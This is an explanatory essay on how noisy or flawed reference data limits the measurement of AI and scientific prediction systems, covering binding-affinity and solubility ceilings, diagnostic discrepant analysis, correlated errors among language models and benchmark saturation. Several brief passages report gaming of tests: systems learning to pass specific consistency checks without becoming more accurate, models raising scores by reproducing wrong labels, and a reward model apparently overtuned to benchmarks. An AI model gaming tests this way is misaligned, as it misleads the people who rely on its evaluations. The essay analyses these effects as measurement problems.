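*The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations* (Ross, Lu and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which at least two assays, or laboratory tests, had measured the same compounds against the same protein. The researchers worked at Schrödinger, which makes FEP+, a program that predicts binding strength by simulating the molecules. Repeats of a single assay typically varied by 0.23 kilocalories per mole, where 1.4 corresponds to a tenfold difference in binding strength. Different assays typically disagreed by 0.91 kilocalories per mole about the difference in binding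 strength between two compounds. *Best practices for constructing, preparing, and evaluating protein-ligand binding affinity benchmarks* (2021) warns that published error estimates usually describe only how repeatable one assay is, which can make the data look far more reliable than they are.

FEP+ predictions differed from the measurements by 1.25, and Ross and colleagues concluded that the program can achieve accuracy comparable to that of experiments. That conclusion is generous because the 0.91 difference between assays includes the errors of both. A perfect prediction would differ from a measurement by only one assay's error, which is about 0.64 if the assays are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated. Subtracting that from 1.25 in quadrature leaves an error of about 1.07 for FEP+ itself, two-thirds larger than an assay's.

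Published limits on correlation can be too low for the same reason. *A natural upper bound to the accuracy of predicting protein stability changes* (2018) calculates that no predictor can exceed a correlation of about 0.8 if the data have a spread of 2 kilocalories per mole and an average uncertainty of 1. But 0.8 is the correlation expected between two equally noisy sets of measurements. A perfect predictor has no noise of its own and would reach nearly 0.9. If the spread of the true values were 1 instead of 2, the limit would fall to about 0.7.

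For years, models have appeared to reach the limits set by noise in the data. *Proteochemometric modeling in a Bayesian framework* simulated the best achievable R², the share of variation explained, for three sets of binding data. These limits averaged 0.80, 0.68 and 0.96, and the paper's models reached 0.75, 0.72 and 0.92. The second model exceeded its average limit, which can happen by chance or because the noise estimate was too high.

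Hanke, Pujalte Ojeda and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroFold*, report a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 between their model's predictions of how strongly proteins bind to RNA and the measured values. They put the limit on this correlation at about 0.6 to 0.7 and warn that much higher scores may reflect overfitting or overlap between training and test data. An earlier model, DeePNAP, had a reported correlation of 0.92, but other researchers measured only 0.35 on a different dataset.

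ZeroFold's errors suggest it can still improve. If the limit on correlation is 0.65, noise accounts for about 58% of the variance in the measurements, which have a standard deviation of 1.35 on a logarithmic scale. A perfect model would then have a typical error of about 1.0, but ZeroFold's is 1.47. Some of the excess may come from predictions that are all too high or too spread out, which doesn't lower the correlation, but a better model could remove those errors too.

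### Two answers about solubility

Chemists measure solubility, the amount of a substance that dissolves, on a scale where one log unit is a factor of ten. Attia, Burns and colleagues (2025) reported in *Data-driven organic solubility prediction at the limit of aleatoric uncertainty* that their two models were close to the limit set by experimental error. Both models had a typical error of 0.83 log units on one test. To estimate the experimental error, the team found 34 solutions that two sources had measured at the same temperature. The two measurements typically differed by 0.75 log units.

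Their other evidence was that both models stopped improving on this test after training on about 500 experiments. The models' predictions also correlated more strongly with each other (0.81) than with the measurements (0.66 and 0.65). Noisy test data would explain this, but so would mistakes both models had learned from the same training data.

Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *SC3*, reached the opposite conclusion, describing the field as "not near a ceiling". Independent sources for 481 substance-solvent pairs differed by an average of only 0.106, while the best of the 31 models they tested had an error of 0.561, about five times as large.

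The two teams' noise estimates differ partly because Attia and colleagues' figure gives extra weight to large disagreements and comes from only eight substances. For one of them, N-acetylglycine in acetonitrile, the two sources differed drastically. Ramani and colleagues also removed sources they judged unreliable, which makes the remaining ones agree better. With those sources included and large disagreements weighted the same way, their estimate rises to 0.356, which is still less than half of Attia and colleagues' 0.75 and below the best model's error.

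Ramani and colleagues admit that their manual corrections were subjective, but the cleaner test separated models whose differences noise might have hidden. FastSolv, one of Attia and colleagues' models, had an error of 0.693 when retrained for this test, clearly worse than the 0.561 of a method based on decision trees. Attia and colleagues were right when they said that further progress would be hard to see without better test data, but their models had not reached the limit.

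Agreement between sources can also make data look too reliable, because databases copy from one another. Genesis Molecular AI's *RUBY* (2026) describes an audit of public drug-potency data that removed or withheld 8.4% of 5.9 million data points. Two databases had assigned measurements for 885 compounds to the same wrong protein, flap endonuclease 1, apparently because its name resembles that of the intended target, FLAP. Comparing the two databases would have shown perfect agreement.

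### What extra information changes

How much error is irreducible depends on the input. Suppose that the noisy recording, where A is right 70% of the time, comes with a video from which a lip-reader identifies the word correctly 90% of the time. If the lip-reader's mistakes are unrelated to the sound, the best possible score rises to 90%. A blurred video from which the lip-reader was right only 60% of the time would not help with this recording, because A would remain the better guess even when the lip-reader chose B.

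Some of the noise in chemistry may also come from missing information. *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources* lists reasons laboratories get different results for the same compound and protein, including temperature, acidity and the length of the experiment. *Assay-Aware BindingDB* (2026) adds such details to binding records, including whether the experimenters checked for distortion from the compound's own fluorescence. A model given these details could predict some of the differences that now look random. Solubility data have a similar problem, because one substance can form several kinds of solid that dissolve differently, and its molecular structure alone does not show which kind a laboratory used.

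Such details can also help a model predict measurement errors. Ross and colleagues mention a compound that stuck to glass containers but not to plastic ones, which distorted its apparent binding strength. A model given the container type could match the reading more closely without predicting the true binding strength any better.

A later outcome, such as a cancer diagnosis two years after a mammogram, removes some errors from the reference but doesn't improve the input. It also adds some irreducible error to the test, because it counts cancers that began after the mammogram.

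No further fact about a headland would settle whether to call it a cliff. Information about which team labelled a picture could still raise a system's score, but the higher score would benefit only users who share that team's definitions.

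## How can a system be measured once it is better than its reference?

A score against a flawed reference cannot show how much better a system is than that reference. Researchers can instead recheck answers, compare several imperfect sources, wait for events to test predictions, look for contradictions in the system's answers, or ask people which of two answers is better. Most of these methods mislead when the check is wrong in the same places as the system, and different AI models often make the same mistakes.

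### Rechecking the answers

When a system and its reference disagree, a better judge can decide which is right. Medical researchers did this with new DNA tests for chlamydia in the 1990s. They rechecked only the samples on which the new test and the comparison method disagreed, a practice called discrepant analysis. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) was an early critique of the practice.

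The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) uses an example of 220 people, 51 of whom have a disease, to illustrate the problem.

| | Both tests right | Only the new test right | Only the old test right | Both tests wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 204 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The two tests disagree on nine people, and a definitive test finds the new one right on eight of them. If researchers correct the old results for those nine and assume the rest are right, the new test appears to be right on 219 of 220 people and to detect 45 of 46 cases. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%. The estimate is too high because nobody rechecked the seven people on whom both tests were wrong.

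Like the review of ImageNet models' apparent mistakes, this procedure can raise the new test's score but not lower it. Even deciding each of the nine by coin toss would, on average, raise the apparent agreement from 95.9% to about 98%.

The disputed cases show which test made fewer mistakes, because shared mistakes add equally to both totals. The new test made seven fewer than the old one, however many they shared. But the disputed cases alone exaggerate the ratio between them. In those cases the new test made one mistake and the old test eight, which suggests the new test made an eighth as many. The true totals are eight and fifteen, so it made about half as many.

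*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that discrepant analysis usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is. Some researchers still report results adjusted in this way. The *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports higher agreement after a recheck of 62 disputed results, 34 of which remained unresolved. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated disputed results but did not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

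The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the cases where the system and its reference agree, as well as the cases where they disagree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this design to Meier (1998). Suppose that the two disagree on 500 of 10,000 items. A recheck finds the system right on 300 of these, the reference right on 150 and both wrong on 50, so the system has made at least 200 mistakes (2.0%) and the reference at least 350 (3.5%). If a random 950 of the 9,500 agreed items contain 19 errors, all 9,500 should contain about 190. Including these raises the system's estimated error rate to 3.9% and the reference's to 5.4%. Because the sample contained only 19 errors, the system's true rate could plausibly be between 3.1% and 5.0%.

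Finding rare errors that a system and its reference share takes a large sample. In the FDA's example, rechecking a random tenth of the 211 cases where the two agreed would miss all seven errors nearly half the time.

Judges who settle disagreements between a system and its reference should not know which answer came from the system, in case they favour people or machines, and they should not know which items are in dispute. They must also be more accurate than both the system and the reference. The FDA warns that a second imperfect test can provide little or no useful information about performance, even when it resolves every disagreement.

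### Three clocks and no true time

Sometimes no better judge exists. Clockmakers have long had this problem, and they solve it by comparing three clocks with one another. They can't observe any clock's error, but they can measure the differences between each pair. If the clocks' errors are unrelated, the variance of each difference (a measure of how widely it fluctuates) is the sum of the two clocks' error variances. Three pairs give three equations for three unknowns, and the solution for clock A is:

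A's error variance = (variance of A − B + variance of A − C − variance of B − C) / 2

If the variance of the difference is 5 between A and B, 10 between A and C, and 13 between B and C, then A's error variance is (5 + 10 − 13) / 2 = 1. The same calculation gives 4 for B and 9 for C. *SimpleClock* (2026), which describes a clock for astronomical instruments, credits this "three-cornered hat" method to Gray and Allan (1974).

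The same calculation could compare two AI models, A and B, and a person, C, when all three estimate the same quantities, but it fails if the models share errors. If the errors of A and B have a covariance of c, which measures how much they rise and fall together, the variance of the difference between A and B falls by 2c because the shared part cancels. The formulas then underestimate the error variances of A and B by c each and overestimate that of C by c.

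For example, suppose that two models and a person all have an error variance of 4, and that the models' errors have a covariance of 3. The difference between the two models then has a variance of 2, and the difference between each model and the person has a variance of 8. The method estimates an error variance of 1 for each model and 7 for the person, although all three are equally accurate.

The failure is obvious when c is larger than A's own error variance, because the formula then gives A a negative variance, which is impossible. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* (2013), which applies the method to astronomical catalogues, reports that this often happens with correlated data. *Noise Parameter Identification in Ensemble of Atomic Clocks* (2026) notes that versions for more than three clocks can also produce negative variances. But as the example of the two models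 and the person shows, a positive variance does not prove that the errors are unrelated. An error that all the clocks share cancels from every pair, so only an outside standard can reveal it.

### The same idea for categories

A similar calculation works for yes-or-no questions. Suppose that three judges make unrelated mistakes and that each is as accurate on "yes" items as on "no" items. Write x for twice the rate at which two judges agree, minus 1. If a is judge A's accuracy, then:

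(2a − 1)² = x for A and B × x for A and C / x for B and C

If A and B agree on 86% of items, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%, the three values of x are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The right-hand side is 0.81, so A is right 95% of the time. The same steps give 90% for B and 80% for C.

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a more general method, which estimates an error table for each judge, showing how often the judge gives each possible answer for each true answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the procedure. The software starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It uses that guess to calculate each judge's error table, then uses the tables to estimate how likely each answer is to be true, which gives reliable judges more weight. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

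Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two medical tests can be enough if researchers use both in two populations with different rates of disease. Each population provides three independent numbers, because the shares of people with each of the four possible combinations of results must add up to 100%. The six numbers are enough to estimate six unknowns: each test's sensitivity and specificity, and the rate of disease in each population. This works only if the tests are equally accurate in both populations.

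Both methods, in their standard forms, also assume that the judges' or tests' mistakes are independent of one another, given the true answer. Suppose that two models and a person are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items. Half of each model's mistakes are on items the other model also gets wrong, while the person's mistakes are independent of the models'. The models then agree with each other on 90% of items and with the person on 82%. From these figures, the formula gives an error rate of 5.3% for each model and 14.2% for the person.

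Statisticians can account for shared errors, but the FDA warns that different versions of the calculation may fit the data equally well and still give very different accuracy estimates. It recommends reporting results under a range of assumptions. Asking one model the same question many times does not solve the problem either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a model's repeated answers are strongly correlated, so a standard version of the method gives biased estimates and understates their uncertainty.

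### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Different AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

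Kim and colleagues also showed that using one model's answers as the reference for others inflates the scores of weaker models, which get credit for repeating its mistakes. It also lowers the scores of models that are better than the reference, because they lose a point whenever they are right and the reference is wrong.

A majority vote doesn't remove shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

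Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the study estimates the number of independent judges they are worth as:

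n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

By this formula the three models are worth about 1.4 independent judges.

Wrong reference labels could inflate this correlation, because when all three models are right and the label is wrong, the study counts three shared errors. Hossain and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But their test used ten weaker judges that were right only about 63% of the time, so most of those judges' apparent errors were real. The three stronger models had a measured error of only about 8%. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the correlation between these models' measured errors would be about 0.56 even if their own mistakes were unrelated.

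Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts are scored against what actually happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from different questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

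*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on numerical estimates. If the three-cornered hat were used on two such models and an equally accurate person, it would estimate the person's error variance as almost four times each model's.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 missed the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted that all 67 would miss only 2.3%. Faults in the answer key or the automatic grading may account for some of the 17. But in a set of 63 programming problems, which were graded by running the code, 18 models all failed the same five.

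Models from different companies can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Mixing strong and weak models helped more in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker models raised that to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

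### Answers that need no judge

Some tasks have an outcome that nobody needs to judge. People can see that a leading chess program wins, even though they can't say whether each of its moves is correct. Forecasts can also be checked against what happens, and a biopsy or later illness can confirm some diagnoses.

Outcomes can be noisy, so it may take many of them to measure a small improvement. Suppose that each of a set of unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and the expected scores are 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.22 for the second. A tester would need about 660 events for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

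Researchers can save effort by following up only the cases on which two systems disagree. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, propose giving both medical tests to everyone and following the health of those whose results differ. This is sound because the aim is to compare patients' outcomes under each test, and patients with the same result on both would get the same treatment either way.

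Sometimes the decision being tested hides the outcome. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of bail. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can find out whether the suspect would have committed another crime if released. A forecast can also change the event it predicts, as when a warning about a bank causes customers to withdraw their money.

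Raw measurements, such as the diffraction data that crystallographers compare with predicted proteins, need no judge either.

A tester can also start from the answer and build a problem around it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be extremely hard, so a tester who picks the primes can mark answers to a problem that nobody could otherwise solve. For speech, a tester can record a script in a quiet room and add traffic noise. The transcript is then reliable even if no listener can make out the words. But problems built this way contain only the difficulties that the tester thought to include. People speak differently beside a real road, for example, so a system's score on these recordings may not predict how well it handles real calls.

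### Contradictions

People can recognise when a system contradicts itself even if they don't know the right answer. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, at least one forecast is wrong. Software engineers have long tested programs this way and call the method metamorphic testing, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

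Fluri and colleagues express such a check as a rule that if inputs are related in one way, their true answers must be related in another. They applied it to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often its rating changed when it should have stayed almost the same.

| Change | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.25 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
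|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

These figures give a minimum for Leela's errors. If two versions of a position have the same true value and Leela's ratings differ by 0.5, at least one rating is wrong by 0.25 or more. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, but at 0% once the move it recommended was played. Searching eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find contradictions turned up to nine times more large failures than random sampling.

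The team also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, using their criminal records. In 78 cases it denied bail but then approved it after the researchers made the suspect's record worse.

A system can pass such checks without being accurate. A forecaster that gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance never contradicts itself about whether an event will happen, but its forecasts contain no information about which events are more likely. Systems can also learn to pass particular checks. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

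Some checks are nevertheless good predictors of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten kinds of check on forecasting systems. Results on some checks correlated above 0.9 with the systems' accuracy once the events were settled, but results on others predicted it poorly. Adjusting a system's forecasts to remove contradictions did not make them more accurate. The team also published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by the end of 2028, so researchers can look for contradictions years before they can measure accuracy.

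Models that agree with themselves more can even make more errors. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce answers, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether they were correct. The models that agreed with themselves most also repeated more medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The result is tentative because it covers only ten models, but a model that always applies the same misconception would both agree with itself and repeat its mistakes.

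*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that the rules themselves can be wrong. Two wordings of a question may differ slightly in meaning, and then different answers do not contradict each other. The rules of chess and probability are less likely to be wrong than rules about language, but they cover fewer tasks.

### Asking which answer is better

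People can also compare two answers directly. They see the answers in random order, without knowing who or what produced them, and choose the better one. As with translations, one answer can be a person's, so a machine can beat that person if the judges can tell that its answer is better.

Suppose one of two systems always gives the better answer, but the judges notice this on only 10% of pairs and guess on the rest. The better system then wins 55% of theKcomparisons, and a tester needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting its lead. If the judges notice the difference on only 2% of pairs, the better system wins 51%, and the tester needs about 19,600 comparisons. A result near 50% can therefore mean either that the systems are equally good or that the judges cannot tell them apart.

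Judges who cannot tell which answer is more accurate may prefer the longer or more fluent one rather than guess at random. Collecting more votes then makes the wrong result look more certain. Telling judges what to look for can help, as it did with the difficult sentences in the Last Translation Benchmark, but someone must first know where the difficulty is.

Treating several AI judges' votes as independent can also create false confidence, because judges that share a blind spot provide little more evidence about a pair than one judge does. Hossain and colleagues collected votes from ten judges on sets of 100 pairs. They found a statistically significant preference in 79% of the sets when they treated each set's 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

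### How atomic clocks replaced the Earth

For most of history the Earth's rotation was the best clock available, and a second was 1/86,400 of a day. By the early 20th century, astronomers had found that the Moon, the Sun and the planets drifted ahead of or behind their predicted positions together, each roughly in proportion to its speed across the sky. The simplest explanation was that the Earth's rotation was uneven. In 1952 astronomers adopted a time scale based on the motions of these bodies instead.

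Physicists built the first practical caesium clock in 1955. Atomic clocks agreed with one another much better than they agreed with the Earth's rotation, but that alone was weak evidence that they were more accurate, because clocks of the same design could share an error. The Moon's orbit provided an independent check, because no laboratory fault could affect it. In the late 1950s, it matched atomic time as closely as astronomers could measure. Geophysicists could also explain the Earth's errors, since tides gradually slow its rotation and winds and movements inside the planet cause smaller changes.

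In 1967 an international agreement redefined the second as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a caesium atom. Timekeepers then used the new clocks to measure the old reference, and they have since added 27 leap seconds to keep civil time close to the Earth's rotation.

An AI system can replace human judgment as the reference if an outside check shows that the system is more accurate. In cancer screening, later diagnoses can provide this check because they can confirm a warning that radiologists rejected. Literary translation has no such check, so the evidence that a machine has surpassed people must come from readers.

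## Does a flat score after human level mean that progress slowed?

A score that flattens just above the human baseline can mean that systems have nearly stopped improving, or that the test no longer measures their improvement. The curve alone cannot show which is true, because any estimate of progress near the top of a test depends heavily on where its ceiling is. Other evidence can help, and on ImageNet it indicates that models kept improving, but less than their scores on the old labels suggest.

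### How AI Impacts measured the human range

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has estimated how long AI took to go from weak to strong human performance on several tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers image classification, measured by top-5 accuracy. Its beginner level is 81% accuracy (19% error), the median score of five people who tried the test, and its trained level is 5.1% error. AI systems took more than 14 years to reach the beginner level, which AlexNet passed in 2012 with 15.3% error. They passed the trained level three years later, in 2015, with 4.5% error. AI Impacts reports that performance then kept improving until 2020, "though slower than earlier".

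AI Impacts does not claim that progress ended at human level, but a reader who sees the curve bend just above the human score could easily conclude that it did. AI Impacts also does not discuss label errors.

Part of the flattening after 2015 arises because there was little error left to remove. The error fell by about 3.6 percentage points a year from 2012 to 2015, which left only 4.5 points. Even a perfect system in 2020, scored against perfect labels, would have meant an average fall of only 0.9 points a year after 2015. In proportional terms, the error fell by about a third each year from 2012 to 2015. Five more years at that rate would have brought it to about 0.6%, which would still look like a slowdown on a graph of accuracy. In a related study, *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts allowed for this problem by looking for a sudden jump in the error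 rate, its logarithm and its inverse.

Game programs are rated by whether they win, so wrong labels cannot lower their scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, ending in 2017, and lists three further years of progress. Draughts programs also took over 30 years, according to AI Impacts (2020). Chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). The Go record shows that game programs can keep improving after they pass the best people, although it does not prove that image or speech systems do.

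Diabetic retinopathy is closer to ImageNet. In the studies behind AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, researchers scored individual experts against the pooled opinion of several experts. A system scored the same way could level off near the experts' scores even if its diagnoses kept improving.

### Two explanations for a flat curve

There are good reasons to expect a real slowdown. Researchers tend to leave a task once they consider it solved. They can also run out of new methods, as may have happened in predicting the structures of single proteins, where most of the successful groups in 2024 relied on AlphaFold. The remaining mistakes are often the hardest to fix, and there are few of them to learn from. Finally, a system trained on human labels can learn the labellers' systematic errors, which could keep its true accuracy close to theirs,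 though random errors need not have this effect.

The evidence that a flat score reflects a limit of the test rather than slower progress is strongest when the score improves without any change to the system. For example, corrected transcripts and scoring rules halved the measured error of IBM's speech system on Switchboard. Results for coding models also suggest a limit of the test, since their best score rose slowly on SWE-bench Verified but quickly on the test that OpenAI recommended in its place.

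A test also becomes less sensitive to gains in ability as scores approach 100%, even if every label is right. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. On the S-shaped curve that researchers usually assume, a small gain in ability raises a score of 95% by about a fifth as much as it raises a score of 50%.

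### What a one-point gain is worth

Researchers often convert scores to log-odds to correct for this loss of sensitivity. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. If the ceiling is below 100%, the score can be measured relative to it:

log-odds relative to the ceiling = ln [score / (ceiling − score)]

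The table shows what a rise from 90% to 91% means under different ceilings. The last column divides each score by the ceiling, which gives the true accuracy if label errors are random and there are many possible answers.

| Assumed ceiling | Gain in log-odds | Implied true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | 90.0% to 91.0% |
| 95% | 0.23 | 94.7% to 95.8% |
| 92% | 0.70 | 97.8% to 98.9% |
| 91.4% | 1.26 | 98.5% to 99.6% |
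| 91.1% | 2.41 | 98.8% to 99.9% |

The ceilings in the third-to-last and last rows differ by less than a point, but the gain in the last row is more than three times as large. With a ceiling of 91.4%, the highest score a perfect classifier could get on ImageNet's old labels, the one-point rise counts for about ten times as much as it does with a ceiling of 100%.

Spurious gains grow in the same way. Suppose the ceiling is 91.4% and a system at 91.0% learns to copy the wrong label on another 0.3% of the items. Its score rises to 91.3%, a gain of 1.39 in log-odds, which is larger than the gain from the real improvement from 90% to 91%. If it copies the wrong label on another 0.1%, it reaches the ceiling and its log-odds become infinite.

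Adjusting scores for the ceiling can mislead badly, as ImageNet's published scores show. EVA-02 matches 91.33% of the old labels, and the older EfficientNet-L2 matches 89.82%. With the unrounded ceiling of 43,964 out of 48,114 images, EVA-02 leads by about 3.6 in log-odds, which would make its odds of being right 35 times as high as EfficientNet-L2's. Rounding the ceiling to 91.4% cuts the lead to 3.1. Under the new labels from Volkov and colleagues, the lead is only 0.10, which makes EVA-02's odds 11% higher. The adjustment fails because EVA-02 got so close to the ceiling partly by reproducing wrong labels.

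### Estimating the ceiling from the answers

The formula above comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who take tests. In its fullest common version, the chance that a test-taker gets an item right is:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. The lower limit, c, allows for guessing, so it is about 25% on a question with four options. The upper limit, d, is the chance that an extremely able test-taker gets the item right. If guessing never works, c is zero and ln [P / (d − P)] equals a(θ − b), so the log-odds measured relative to the upper limit rise linearly with ability.

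Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, tried adding the upper limit to allow for careless mistakes by able students. It improved the fit on only two of four data sets and generally didn't change the students' estimated abilities. The upper limit matters more for AI benchmarks, because even a perfect system will usually be marked wrong on a mislabeled item.

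*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used the answers of 114 models to estimate an upper limit on accuracy for each test item. Of 19,164 items, 12,357 had a limit above 99.9% and 151 had a limit below 0.1%. A low limit can mean that the label is wrong, that the question is ambiguous, or that the item is too hard for today's best models. This makes the method risky for judging whether progress has slowed, because if all current models get the same hard questions wrong, the estimated limits drop and a real slowdown looks like a fault in the test.

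The estimates can also be unstable. One mislabelled item's upper limit was 73% in one fit and near zero in another that started from different values. The audit therefore compared how well limits of exactly 0 and exactly 1 explained each item's results. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 items that this comparison flagged most strongly to be mislabelled. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) tested versions of the theory with one to four parameters per item and found that adding parameters did not consistently improve the results.

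A ceiling adjustment would wrongly benefit Skywork-Reward V2, a model that rates other models' answers, because it agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

### Saturated or stuck?

In a study of 60 language-model benchmarks that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Akhtar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flat score. A benchmark has stagnated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. It is saturated when those scores are also close to its ceiling. Stagnation can end when a new method arrives, as they say happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, or that the test cannot measure what they still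 get wrong.

Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its estimated margin of error:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An index value of at least 0.7 counts as high, and at least 0.9 as very high. 29 benchmarks (48%) reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. But the formula contains no ceiling, and the study uses the best observed score instead. If the top five models all scored 40%, the index would be as high as if they all scored 95%. Scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated below the ceiling.

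The index also treats a test as if it had far fewer questions. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth scores 88%, the index is 0.82, or high saturation. If all 10,000 questions are counted, the same gap is clearly significant and the index is practically zero. Counting every question left the benchmarks in a similar order, but 82% of them moved to a different one of the study's five saturation bands.

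The study does not show whether wrong labels cause saturation. Saturation was more common among the 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems, which include wrong answers. But those benchmarks were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the others. Developers have had more time to improve their scores on older tests, and critics have had more time to find faults in them.

### Joining many tests on one scale

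Researchers can follow progress after a test saturates by linking it to harder tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index links 41 benchmarks by comparing the results of models that took more than one of them. It gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The index does not model label errors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a curve that runs to 100% on every benchmark, although *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that errors can cap scores below 100%. The effect could be large on a single test. With a slope of 0.21, the value Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI, a rise from 90% to 91% corresponds to about 0.6 index points. If the ceiling were 91.4%, the same rise would correspond to about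 6 points, almost a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Results from other benchmarks reduce this error in the estimate of a model's overall capability, but a test with many wrong labels may still be rated harder than it is. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an extension by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, accounts for guessing but leaves score ceilings to future work. It also found that old curves can stop rising because newer models weren't tested. The eight tests that best represent its group of older question-answering benchmarks had no results from models released after mid-2024, so the apparent human lead on them doesn't show whether humans still outperform current models.

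Ho and colleagues found no slowdown among the leading models up to late 2025. If anything, the yearly gain roughly doubled after the spring of 2024, though their method also flagged accelerations in 38% of simulations that had none. This is good evidence against a general halt in AI progress but weak evidence about any one task, because the index uses a single number to describe a model's ability. They found that several Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on a coding test and lower than it predicted on a test that used images. A rising index could therefore hide a stall in image recognition.

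### Evidence from the same task

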